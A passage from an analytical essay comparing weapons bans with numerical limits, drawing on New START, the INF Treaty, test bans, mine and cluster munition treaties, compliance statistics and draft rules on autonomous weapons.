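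The CTBTO is preparing for inspections anyway. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, with one team playing the inspectors and another the suspected state, as Floyd said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The CTBTO's network of monitoring stations and laboratories is already collecting data and will have 337 sites when complete.

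Washington and Beijing could also arrange visits of their own, as Washington and Moscow did in 1988. According to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026), the Trump administration is pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. But even a visit to Lop Nor might not settle the 2020 charge, because the radioactive gases that inspectors look for decay within weeks or months. Inspectors would probably have to find the cavity itself.

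## Nuclear missiles: numerical ceilings and the elimination of a class

Limits on nuclear missiles are the main exception Lamberth and Scharre allow to their claim about simple bans. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed on a series of ceilings for long-range missiles and bombers. The rules eventually ran to hundreds of pages, and both sides kept to the limits for most of that time. In 1987 they also agreed to eliminate one class of missile. Because the same two governments wrote both kinds of rule for similar weapons, the comparison between the two is closer than most.

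### Counting what a satellite can see

The first ceilings applied to launchers. The SALT agreements (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) of 1972 and 1979 limited the silos and submarine tubes from which each side could fire missiles, and the second agreement also limited bombers. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a sceptical paper for the Heritage Foundation, explains that negotiators chose launchers because the Soviet Union refused to admit the inspectors needed to count warheads. Satellites can photograph silos but cannot show how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone.

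This made the limit easy to check but left out much of what mattered, because both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. By 1990 the United States had 13,292 warheads on 1,966 missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union had 11,006 on 2,470, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990).

The 1979 agreement, which the United States never ratified, also let each side introduce only one new type of light land-based missile. The United States accused the Soviet Union of building two, but the Soviet Union replied that the second, the SS-25, was a permitted update of an older missile.

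### How a ceiling became checkable

SALT relied on satellites to count missiles, but satellites cannot reliably count missiles on trucks and trains, which can be moved and hidden. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which was in force from 1994 to 2009, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. *LOOKING BACK* (2007), by Gottemoeller, who was later the chief American negotiator of New START, puts the length of the treaty's verification protocol at 500 pages.

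Because nobody could look inside every missile, START I used *counting rules*, which assigned each type a fixed number of warheads. Negotiators agreed to count the Soviet SS-N-23, a submarine missile, as four warheads, although the Soviet Union had apparently tested it with as many as ten. A submarine with 16 of them counted as 64 warheads but might have carried 160. An American bomber equipped for cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry twenty, so the first 150 such bombers could carry 1,500 warheads that did not count toward the treaty's limit of 6,000. The actual number of warheads could therefore exceed the limit, but both sides could calculate the official total in the same way.

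Declarations and notifications also made cheating harder, because a state that cheated had to make sure every later notification, satellite picture and inspection matched its declarations.

The Office of Technology Assessment described a trick called hot bunking, in which a state builds more mobile launchers than it is allowed and rotates them through its lawful garages. An observer who counts the launchers at a base then always sees the permitted number. If each missile carried a *unique identifier*, such as a serial number, an observer who visited repeatedly would find numbers that are not on the declared list. START I required identifiers on mobile missiles, and New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. These identifiers were simpler than the tags Fetter and Garwin proposed, because the owner applied them.

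New START also let inspectors check warhead counts. At a missile or submarine base, the host had to declare how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

As with tags, the inspectors do not have to count the whole force. Suppose that Russia had secretly put one extra warhead on 47 of its roughly 470 deployed missiles, a gain of about 3% of its warhead limit. New START let the United States check the warhead count on up to ten missiles a year. If the inspectors chose ten at random each year, their chance of finding at least one false declaration would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, within one year and about 88% within two. If Russia had altered only five missiles, the chance within a year would fall to about 10%, but the gain would be trivial.

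### New START's record

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START I had used an assigned number. Each bomber, however, counted as one warhead.

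New START's verification system was less costly and complex than START's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, the State Department reported in *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

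In 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. Russia formally suspended its participation in the treaty on 28 February 2023. President Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, an objection campaigners later made to Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban. The United States stopped sending its own data in March and its notifications in June.

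Without inspections or data, American officials became less certain. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads at its last data update, and officials thought it might have slightly exceeded that limit for part of the year. They did not think this threatened American security, and they acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all doubt. That Russia stayed so close to the limit suggests the ceiling was restraining it, and Gottemoeller has warned that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States.

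New START allowed one five-year extension, which the two presidents used in 2021, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

Trump instead called for a "modernized" treaty, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. American officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Six months after New START expired, Washington was still refusing to discuss extending them, according to Kommersant.

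### From a few missiles to none

The INF Treaty could have set another ceiling. In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles there while offering to negotiate. Reagan wanted a proposal he could put in one sentence, and in 1981 Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, suggested that both sides have none. Perle expected Moscow to refuse, and it did, because it would have had to give up missiles already in the field while the United States gave up missiles that did not yet exist.

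In 1982 the two chief delegates privately sketched a limit of 75 launchers each in Europe, but both capitals rejected it. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal that would have removed the missiles from Europe and left each side 100 warheads elsewhere. On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev gave up those 100 warheads too and accepted a worldwide ban.

Even people who distrusted the treaty thought a limit of zero would be easier to check. Dewey doubted that anyone could verify an agreement on these missiles with confidence, but he wrote that August that a base of zero would help. The West used satellites to count the SS-20's canisters and garages rather than the missiles themselves, and estimates of the spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher. If Moscow had 800 launchers rather than the 440 that Washington estimated, halving them would leave 400 when the West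 expected 220.

In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about lawful cover that Fetter and Garwin had made. Considering only monitoring, it preferred banning a type of mobile missile to limiting its numbers. Gottemoeller also judged that the global ban made the INF Treaty easier to verify.

The American government acted as if it agreed. On 24 August 1987, a month after Gorbachev's concession, it dropped its demand for permanent monitors at factories, repair shops and storage sites, and reduced the number of sites it wanted to inspect at short notice. But it may also have done this to keep Soviet inspectors out of American factories.

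Even a ban needed a great deal of inspection at first. The two countries declared missiles, launchers and equipment at 133 Soviet sites and 34 American ones, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty also set temporary ceilings so that neither side would gain an advantage during the reductions.

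Besides watching the destruction, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. The final treaty also let each side station monitors at the gates of one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk needed watching because it still assembled the SS-25, a lawful long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20. The ban therefore made it easier to tell legal missiles from illegal ones, but did not remove the problem. All inspections under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001.

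### The missile with a disputed range

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whatever warheads they carried. Missiles launched from ships or aircraft were exempt. The wording was clear, but nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it, and a short test flight does not prove that the missile could not fly further. The lower limit caused resentment from the start. Soviet officials maintained that the SS-23 had never flown 500 km in a test and was included only because the Americans had insisted.

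In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Officials had raised the matter with senators in a closed meeting in 2012. According to *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan 2017), they later gave Moscow the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests, but kept the evidence from the public to protect their sources. The treaty's commission for disputes met in late 2016 for the first time since 2003 but settled nothing. The *New York Times* reported that by early 2017 Russia had two battalions with the missile, each with about four launchers.

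American officials publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017. Russia acknowledged that it existed but said it complied with the treaty. In January 2019 Russia displayed the launch canister in Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 km, 20 km below the limit.

Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, had given a different account two months earlier. The treaty let each side test sea-launched and air-launched missiles of any range from fixed launchers on land. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each set of tests could pass for lawful, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

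Russia in turn said that American armed drones and target missiles broke the treaty, and that the launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that those launchers lacked the necessary software, among other things. Ryan, writing before the range dispute came to a head, concluded that if press reports were accurate, Russia had definitely violated the treaty and the United States had come close.

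In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. It then gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States launched a cruise missile from land that flew more than 500 km, using the same type of launcher as its base in Romania. The test did not show that the Romanian base could have fired such a missile, but it made Russia's concern harder to dismiss.

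### Zero and 1,550 compared

Once inspectors had gone, a breach of the total ban was easier to identify than a breach of the ceiling. American intelligence could treat eight launchers as a breach because Russia was allowed none. Under the Reykjavik formula, the same eight launchers might have been lawful if Russia had kept them in Asia. Under New START, American officials could not tell whether Russia had a few warheads too many. However, Washington considered that possible excess minor, while the accusation over the 9M729 led to the collapse of the INF Treaty.

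The ban also needed access for a shorter time. The American inspection agency's INF work cost about $40 million a year in 1990, but it shrank after the missiles were gone. Inspections under a ceiling have to continue as long as the ceiling does. Continuing the INF inspections would probably not have exposed the later breach, because inspectors could visit only sites that the treaty listed, and a new missile could be kept elsewhere.

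New START expired after Russia had stopped cooperating because of the war in Ukraine, and the INF Treaty ended because Russia apparently wanted the missiles it banned. Neither treaty ended because its limit was impossible to check. Russian officials had complained publicly since 2007 that the INF Treaty bound only two countries, and in 2008 they proposed making the ban worldwide. Some Russian military leaders wanted to deploy the missiles against neighbours such as China. As with mines, a total ban left a state that wanted a few weapons no lawful choice except withdrawal. Allowing a small number might have kept Russia in the treaty, but it would also have made any excess harder to prove.

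### Two governments at peace

Both kinds of nuclear treaty had the two advantages that Lamberth and Scharre point to: they had few parties and operated in peacetime. Each government could respond to the other in kind, as Washington did when it withheld its data, and the parties could wait to discuss a doubtful missile test at a meeting. Missiles also need silos, bases and submarines that satellites can watch, and they stay in service for decades, while an army can fire its cluster shells in an afternoon.

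The advantage of having only two parties is now disappearing. China has more than 600 warheads and could pass 1,000 by 2030. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the statement also gave no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

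Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that the United States, Russia and China pledge to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2022, when the United States and Russia last exchanged figures, they had 659 and 540. Lewis puts China at about 492, so none of the three would have to make cuts. As under SALT, satellites could do the counting without inspectors, and warheads would be unlimited. The three would still have to agree on what to count, since China has about 150 empty silos and would reach about 642 if it filled them.

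## What the cases and the statistics show together

The table lists the main rules from the seven cases. "Limit" covers every kind of graduated regime. Military value is a judgement of how much the main users wanted the weapon when states agreed on the rule. A breach counts only if the rule bound the state at the time.

| Rule | Type | Checks | Military value | Parties | Breaches by parties | Withdrawals |
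|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1925 | Ban on use | None | Moderate | Over 140 today | Italy, Iraq | None |
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936 | Limit on manner of use | None | High | Main naval powers | Germany, Britain, United States | None |
| City bombing, 1939 pledges | Ban while the enemy kept it | None | High | Britain, France, Germany | Britain, Germany | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Ban except underground | Satellites, sensors | Low, with underground tests allowed | Over 120 | None clear | None |
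| Biological weapons, 1972 | Ban | None | Low, except to Moscow | About 190 | Soviet Union | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1974 | Limit of 150 kilotons | Seismometers, later visits | Moderate | Two | None proved | None |
| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | Limit on targets and delivery | None | High | Over 110 | Russia, if reports are right | None |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Ban on a class | Satellites, inspectors until 2001 | High | Two | Russia | United States |
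| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Ban | Inspectors | Moderate | 193 | Syria; others accused | None |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Ban on one design | None | Low | About 110 | None established | None |
| Mines, 1996 | Technical limits | None | High | Over 100 | Russia | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Ban, not in force | Worldwide sensors | High for newer nuclear powers | 179 ratifications | Russia and China accused | Russia withdrew its ratification |
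| Mines, 1997 | Ban | Reports, campaigners | High | 162 | Ukraine | Five |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Ban with a technical exemption | Reports, campaigners | High | 112 | None confirmed; Mali suspected | One |
| Long-range missiles, 2010 | Ceiling | Satellites, data, inspectors | High | Two | Russia, by suspending it | None; expired |

Parties broke six of the ten bans and probably four of the five limits. This is weak evidence that bans are better obeyed, because the sample is tiny and the treaties differ in size. If each party independently has a 1% chance of breaking a treaty, the chance that at least one does so is about 86% for a treaty with 193 parties and about 2% for a treaty with two. One proven large-scale violator among the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore a better record than one violator in a two-party treaty.

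The pattern of withdrawals is clearer. All seven withdrawals from treaties in force were from bans. Russia broke the 1996 limits on mines without withdrawing from them, and it suspended New START rather than withdrawing.

### A century of wars

Statistical work on the laws of war covers many more cases. In *Compliance with the Laws of War*, Morrow and Jo (2006) assembled data on how each state in the interstate wars of the twentieth century treated each of its enemies on nine issues. One case is France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and Jo scored each case on two scales of one to four, one for how serious the breaches were and one for how often they happened.

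In the draft that he presented at the IILJ seminar in 2009, Morrow set aside declarations of war, because a state cannot answer a surprise attack with a surprise attack of its own once the war has begun. For the other eight issues he multiplied the two scores and sorted the results into four levels:

- full compliance, with no reported breaches
- high compliance, with minor breaches or rare major ones
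- low compliance, with common major breaches
- noncompliance, with so many major breaches that the rule hardly mattered

Of the 947 cases for which he had direct evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none. Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree, with the two sides no more than one level apart in more than nine cases out of ten.

That resemblance does not prove reciprocity, since a brutal war may make both sides behave badly for the same reasons. Reciprocity is also hard to measure, because if each side copies the other, cause runs in both directions and an ordinary statistical model exaggerates the effect. In a technical supplement to the draft, Morrow (2016) therefore estimated it in two ways. The first used the enemy's actual conduct in an ordered probit, a method for predicting which of several ranked categories a case falls into. The second replaced that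 conduct with a prediction based on other facts about the war, which removes the exaggeration but makes the estimates less precise. In all twelve versions of the second analysis, worse conduct by one side went with worse conduct by the other. The response was about twice as strong when both had ratified the relevant treaty.

The main weakness is that each score covers a whole war, so the data cannot link a particular breach to a particular reply. The dates of first breaches help a little, because they show that once one side had broken a rule, the other had an almost five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days.

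Chemical and biological weapons had the best compliance record of the eight issues. Ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded and prisoners followed in that order, and the treatment of civilians came last. The gap between best and worst was about one level of compliance, such as from high to low. No other factor that Morrow tested had a larger effect, though the enemy's conduct had about as large an effect when both sides had ratified. *Order within Anarchy*, the 2014 book that grew out of Morrow's draft, ranks the same issues first and last.

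### Who can break the rule

Morrow explains the ranking the same way he explains the restraint on gas in the world wars, by how easily a soldier acting alone can break each rule. The rules at the bottom of the list protect civilians and men trying to surrender, whom any soldier with a rifle can shoot. In the book's final chapter, *Conclusion*, Morrow (2014) again finds that states show more restraint where military authorities can keep close control.

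How simple a rule is does not predict its rank well. The ban on killing prisoners is as absolute as the ban on gas and about as easy to understand, yet the treatment of prisoners ranks seventh of the eight. Aerial bombing ranks fourth, though no treaty on it ever took effect, and the treatment of the wounded and of prisoners ranks lower despite detailed conventions protecting them.

Morrow's method also overstates compliance with the gas rule. He assumed that any state could have obtained gas, so he counted a side as complying if the specialist histories reported no use, even if that side had no gas. But he left sides without an air force out of the figures on bombing. Of the 102 pairs of enemies he examined for chemical and biological weapons, 79 had no reported use by either side. In the nine pairs where both sides used them, the combined record was worse than for any other issue, including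 the treatment of civilians. Nine pairs is a small sample, but the figures suggest that the gas rule prevents first use and does little to limit use after that.

Central control prevents accidents and atrocities by individual soldiers, but not violations that governments choose to commit, which do more harm. In Morrow's data, compliance was low or absent in 58% of cases where state policy lay behind the breaches and in 33% where soldiers had acted on their own. Syria's sarin attacks and the Soviet biological programme were both centrally controlled. A ban on possession makes control easier because it keeps the weapon out of soldiers' hands, but an army can achieve much of this without a ban by locking the weapon up and letting only senior commanders release it.

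### Clear breaches and doubtful ones

If bright lines help states enforce a rule, armies should respond more firmly to a clear breach than to a doubtful one. In his 2009 draft, Morrow found this pattern only where the two sides had not both ratified the treaty. Where both had ratified, legal clarity made almost no difference. He advised readers to put little weight on that result, because there were only ten cases in which both sides had ratified and the legal status of the breach was in dispute, and both sides had behaved well in all ten. Elsewhere in the draft, he nevertheless wrote that states respond more strongly to clear violations.

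In his published work, clarity matters for a state's own restraint rather than for its response to an enemy's breach. Morrow (2014), in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, again asks whether clear violations draw stronger responses, but concludes that one condition under which democracies fail to hold back is a lack of clarity about what restraint means. Neither version compares bans with limits, because Morrow's measure records whether lawyers would dispute a particular act. Sinking a merchant ship without warning, which breaks a limit, can be as clear a violation as firing a gas shell, which breaks a ban.

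The lawyer Eric Posner accepts that unclear rules can destroy mutually beneficial cooperation. But in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, he adds that precise rules are hard to write in advance because nobody knows how technology will change. For example, the drafters of the 1899 rule had thought of gas shells, but in 1915 Germany used gas cylinders.

### Thresholds in the laboratory

Laboratory games about climate change provide separate evidence that certainty about a threshold helps people cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg divided volunteers into groups of ten and let them contribute money to a common effort. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew exactly what it was, but most failed when they knew only its range.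 Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less.

A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each of ten players will lose €30 unless the group contributes €100. If the other nine have given €90, the last player gains by paying €10 to save €30. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from €50 to €150, with every value equally likely. Each extra euro then lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 30 cents to the player who pays it and €3 to the group, so a selfish player keeps the euro and the group falls short.

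When the range is narrower, each euro contributed reduces the risk more. If the range is less than €30 wide, an extra euro gains the contributor more than a euro, and cooperation becomes rational again. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges of different widths in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found a similarly sharp change in behaviour between narrow and wide ones.

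But these experiments concern natural thresholds, and a group that crosses one suffers whatever anyone decides. A state that exceeds a legal limit is punished only if another state notices, is sure enough to act, and is willing to accept the consequences of acting. British officials noticed Japan's use of gas in China and did nothing. A legal limit works like the threshold in the experiments only if the parties believe that crossing it will end everyone's restraint, as Britain and Germany feared a gas attack would.

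The experiments also support clear limits in general, rather than bans in particular. The players did not have to reach zero or give all they had. They coordinated on an ordinary number because everybody knew it, much as the United States and Russia did on 1,550 warheads. But a precise limit gives nobody a reason to do more than it requires, and the United States and the Soviet Union tested bombs up to their limit of 150 kilotons.

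### States that would have complied anyway

States may comply with a treaty only because it requires little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States comply with shallow agreements without enforcement, so a high rate of compliance shows little about whether treaties can restrain a state that wants to cheat. Downs and his colleagues argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

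Morrow's raw figures fit this objection fairly well. States complied fully in 42% of cases where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39% of the others. Ratification appears to matter only after he controls for the issue, the enemy's conduct and the type of government. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2011), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied the killing of civilians in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians, even when both sides were parties. Their result and Morrow's can both be right, since the treatment of civilians is the issue on which the states in Morrow's data behaved worst.

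Selection can also be part of how a treaty works. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton interprets Morrow's theory to mean that ratification reveals what a state is willing to accept but does not change it. A state that learns its enemy's intentions from ratification can train its soldiers to expect restraint. Chilton infers that campaigners should not press reluctant governments to ratify, because ratification under pressure reveals less about a government's intentions.

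The best evidence that weapons treaties do more than attract states that would have complied anyway is that some states gave up weapons they wanted. Britain destroyed its M85 bomblets over military objections, and the Pentagon cancelled a laser that the US Army was about to buy. But the evidence for selection is also strong. Five states left the mine ban when they felt more threatened, and the countries responsible for most cluster munition use never joined the ban on those weapons.

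### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Selection is a particular problem in judging the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, because most of its roughly 190 members have never shown much interest in nuclear weapons. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used statistical methods meant to separate the treaty's effect from the preferences of the states that joined. They found strong selection, but members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than comparable states outside the treaty. No method can fully account for governments' private intentions, but the result suggests that the treaty itself had some effect.

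The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combines a ban with a limit. It lets the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, at least until they negotiate disarmament, and forbids every other member to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Members may still use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the quantities of that material. They measure it in "significant quantities", each the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity in time to raise the alarm before a state could turn it into a weapon.

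Such accounting becomes harder as a plant grows. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore adds cameras, seals and continuous monitoring. It also has to look for undeclared activity. Iraq pursued a bomb in secret during the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared material, and the agency afterwards drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. In North Korea the accounts did help expose a problem, because samples taken in 1992 did not match the plutonium the country had declared. North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

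No member outside the five may build even one bomb, so the quantity limits do not weaken the ban. But they allow a state to lawfully come close to building one. The treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a member can enrich uranium almost to weapons grade as long as it does so under inspection and for a declared peaceful purpose.

### Wanted and unwanted weapons

Low military value explains the success of the ban on blinding lasers better than it explains the other cases. The United States and Russia wanted their long-range missiles more than almost any other weapon, yet both stayed at or near New START's limits for most of the treaty's life. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, signed a ban on them and secretly built them anyway. Italy, Iraq and Syria found gas useful enough to use, each against a target that could not easily retaliate with gas when the attacks began.

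A weapon's military value has a clearer effect on which type of rule states choose than on whether they obey it. Governments that depended on a weapon usually preferred limits to a ban or stayed out of the ban, as Russia, China and the United States did with mines and cluster munitions. The missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in 1987 are an exception. Both governments gave them up partly because each could still reach the other with long-range missiles.

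### What inspectors see

Even two states that would both gain from a limit may be unable to check it safely. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors need enough access to confirm that a state is complying, but the same access can reveal where an enemy should strike. If any access sufficient for the first would also allow the second, the states keep arming. Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War.

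Inspections can endanger the inspected state, as they did in Iraq. American intelligence used the UN inspections there to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of the services' sites. Even a government with no banned weapons left could have had good reason to keep inspectors away from those sites.

A ban can ease this trade-off. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling keep visiting bases where missiles stand ready for use, while those enforcing the INF Treaty's ban watched the missiles being destroyed and checked the old sites for some years, after which inspections ended. Washington also narrowed its inspection demands after Moscow agreed to give up all the missiles covered by the treaty, though each side still kept monitors at the gates of one of the other's factories. But because a small hidden force gives a greater advantage under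 a ban, a state that takes cheating seriously may want to search sites unrelated to the banned weapon.

How bad the trade-off is also depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe classify technologies by two properties. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets a close look would expose. Agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated.

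Missile silos are easy to distinguish and have no civilian use, so inspection can be narrow. Chemical plants are closely tied to the rest of the economy, but inspectors can concentrate on a few chemicals and large plants. Biology is the hardest to inspect, because civilian and weapons work can share the same fermenters and the samples are tiny. Some writers on AI rely on the same pattern. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that verification has succeeded where a state could tell the forbidden project from civilian work and the project stood apart from the rest of the economy.

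This theory explains the difference between the chemical and biological treaties better than the form of the rule does, since both treaties are bans. It also explains why the ceiling on nuclear missiles and the ban on them could both be verified. It applies less well to mines and cluster munitions, because campaigners monitor those bans mostly by collecting remnants of the weapons after use and so rarely need access to an army's secrets.

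### Coordination, detection and stigma

Britain and Germany's restraint with gas in the Second World War is the best evidence that a simple rule helps enemies coordinate, since both already knew the line "no gas". But their pledges not to bomb civilians were almost as simple and collapsed within a year, and the submarine rules failed although captains knew them. Simplicity helped two enemies who already preferred restraint, but it could not make restraint the better choice for a navy that expected to win by sinking merchant ships.

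Negotiators in peacetime need a focal point less. American and Soviet officials spent years settling ceilings and counting rules that neither side could have guessed without talking. A limit of zero still helped when other numbers seemed arbitrary, as in the talks on the 1996 test ban and in Reagan's one-sentence proposal on missiles. Total bans on mines and cluster munitions united the governments that wanted them but did not bring in the main users. The CCW's rules on mines brought in many of those users but required much less.

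The best-supported advantage of a ban is that violations are easier to detect, provided that inspectors can recognise the forbidden object. The United States could accuse Russia over its medium-range missile on the basis of a few launchers because the treaty allowed none. A photograph of a freshly laid mine can show that a party has broken the Ottawa Convention, while nobody could have measured a 1% failure rate for cluster munitions in combat. In Syria, one sarin attack was evidence of an undeclared chemical weapons programme. The advantage disappears for tear gas, which police are allowed to hold, and for germs, which laboratories need. It is small for blinding lasers, because a lawful laser at close range can cause the same injury as a banned one.

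Nuclear tests are a mixed case. The 1996 ban leaves less room for a militarily useful breach, but it removed the lawful explosions that had helped each side calibrate its instruments. Detection alone also did not lead to compliance. After American officials identified the Russian missile, Russia kept it and the treaty collapsed.

The effect of stigma is harder to isolate, because governments find it easiest to condemn weapons they can do without. The strongest examples of its influence are the cancelled American laser and Britain's bomblets, where political leaders overrode military plans during a public campaign. Gas already carried a stigma before 1925. Morrow cites the political scientist Richard Price, who traced the taboo against chemical weapons to an old fear of poisoning, so the stigma may have shaped the protocol's wording more than the reverse. Thailand voted for resolutions supporting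 the ban on cluster munitions and later fired cluster munitions at Cambodia. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine ban despite the criticism, though all five waited out the six months' notice before they were free to lay mines.

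## Autonomous weapons: the two-tier proposal

A ban makes cheating easier to detect only if outsiders can recognise what is banned, and autonomous weapons are unusually hard to recognise. The ICRC (2026) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so their sensors and software determine what they strike and when.

Navies and air forces have used weapons that fit this definition for decades. The American Phalanx gun shoots down missiles that approach a ship too fast for its crew to react. The Israeli Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar, then dives on it. Both attack a narrow range of objects, usually in places with few civilians. The newer worry is cheap drones that search for people to attack.

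### From a total ban to two tiers

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that began work in 2013, at first demanded a ban on all fully autonomous weapons before armies adopted them. Such a ban was hard to define. Banning every weapon that picks its own target would take away the guns that protect navy ships, but banning only more capable future machines would let states say that none of their weapons were covered.

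The *two-tier approach* prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. The ICRC proposed a version of it in 2021. The ICRC (2026) wants to keep the worst autonomous weapons out of use but does not seek to outlaw them all. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC asked for two prohibitions, on weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and on weapons that target people. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) has moved the same way, and counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument to "regulate" autonomous weapons.

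The change made the proposal more acceptable but harder to enforce, because an army that is allowed to own and train with some autonomous weapons can hide banned ones among them.

### What the draft text forbids

CCW states gave the subject to a group of governmental experts, which worked on a shared draft from 2024 to 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a version of that draft, covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Setting the target's parameters in advance does not count as intervention.

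The draft's first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or, for some other reason, cannot be used lawfully. It also prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the second tier, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For example, they should limit a weapon's types of target, the area and duration of its operation, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and be able to switch it off in time.

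Existing law already forbids almost everything in the first tier, since an army may not use a weapon that it cannot use lawfully. Unlike the ban on gas, the ban in the draft names no class of device, so each army would decide for itself whether its weapons are prohibited.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for two additions that go beyond existing law:

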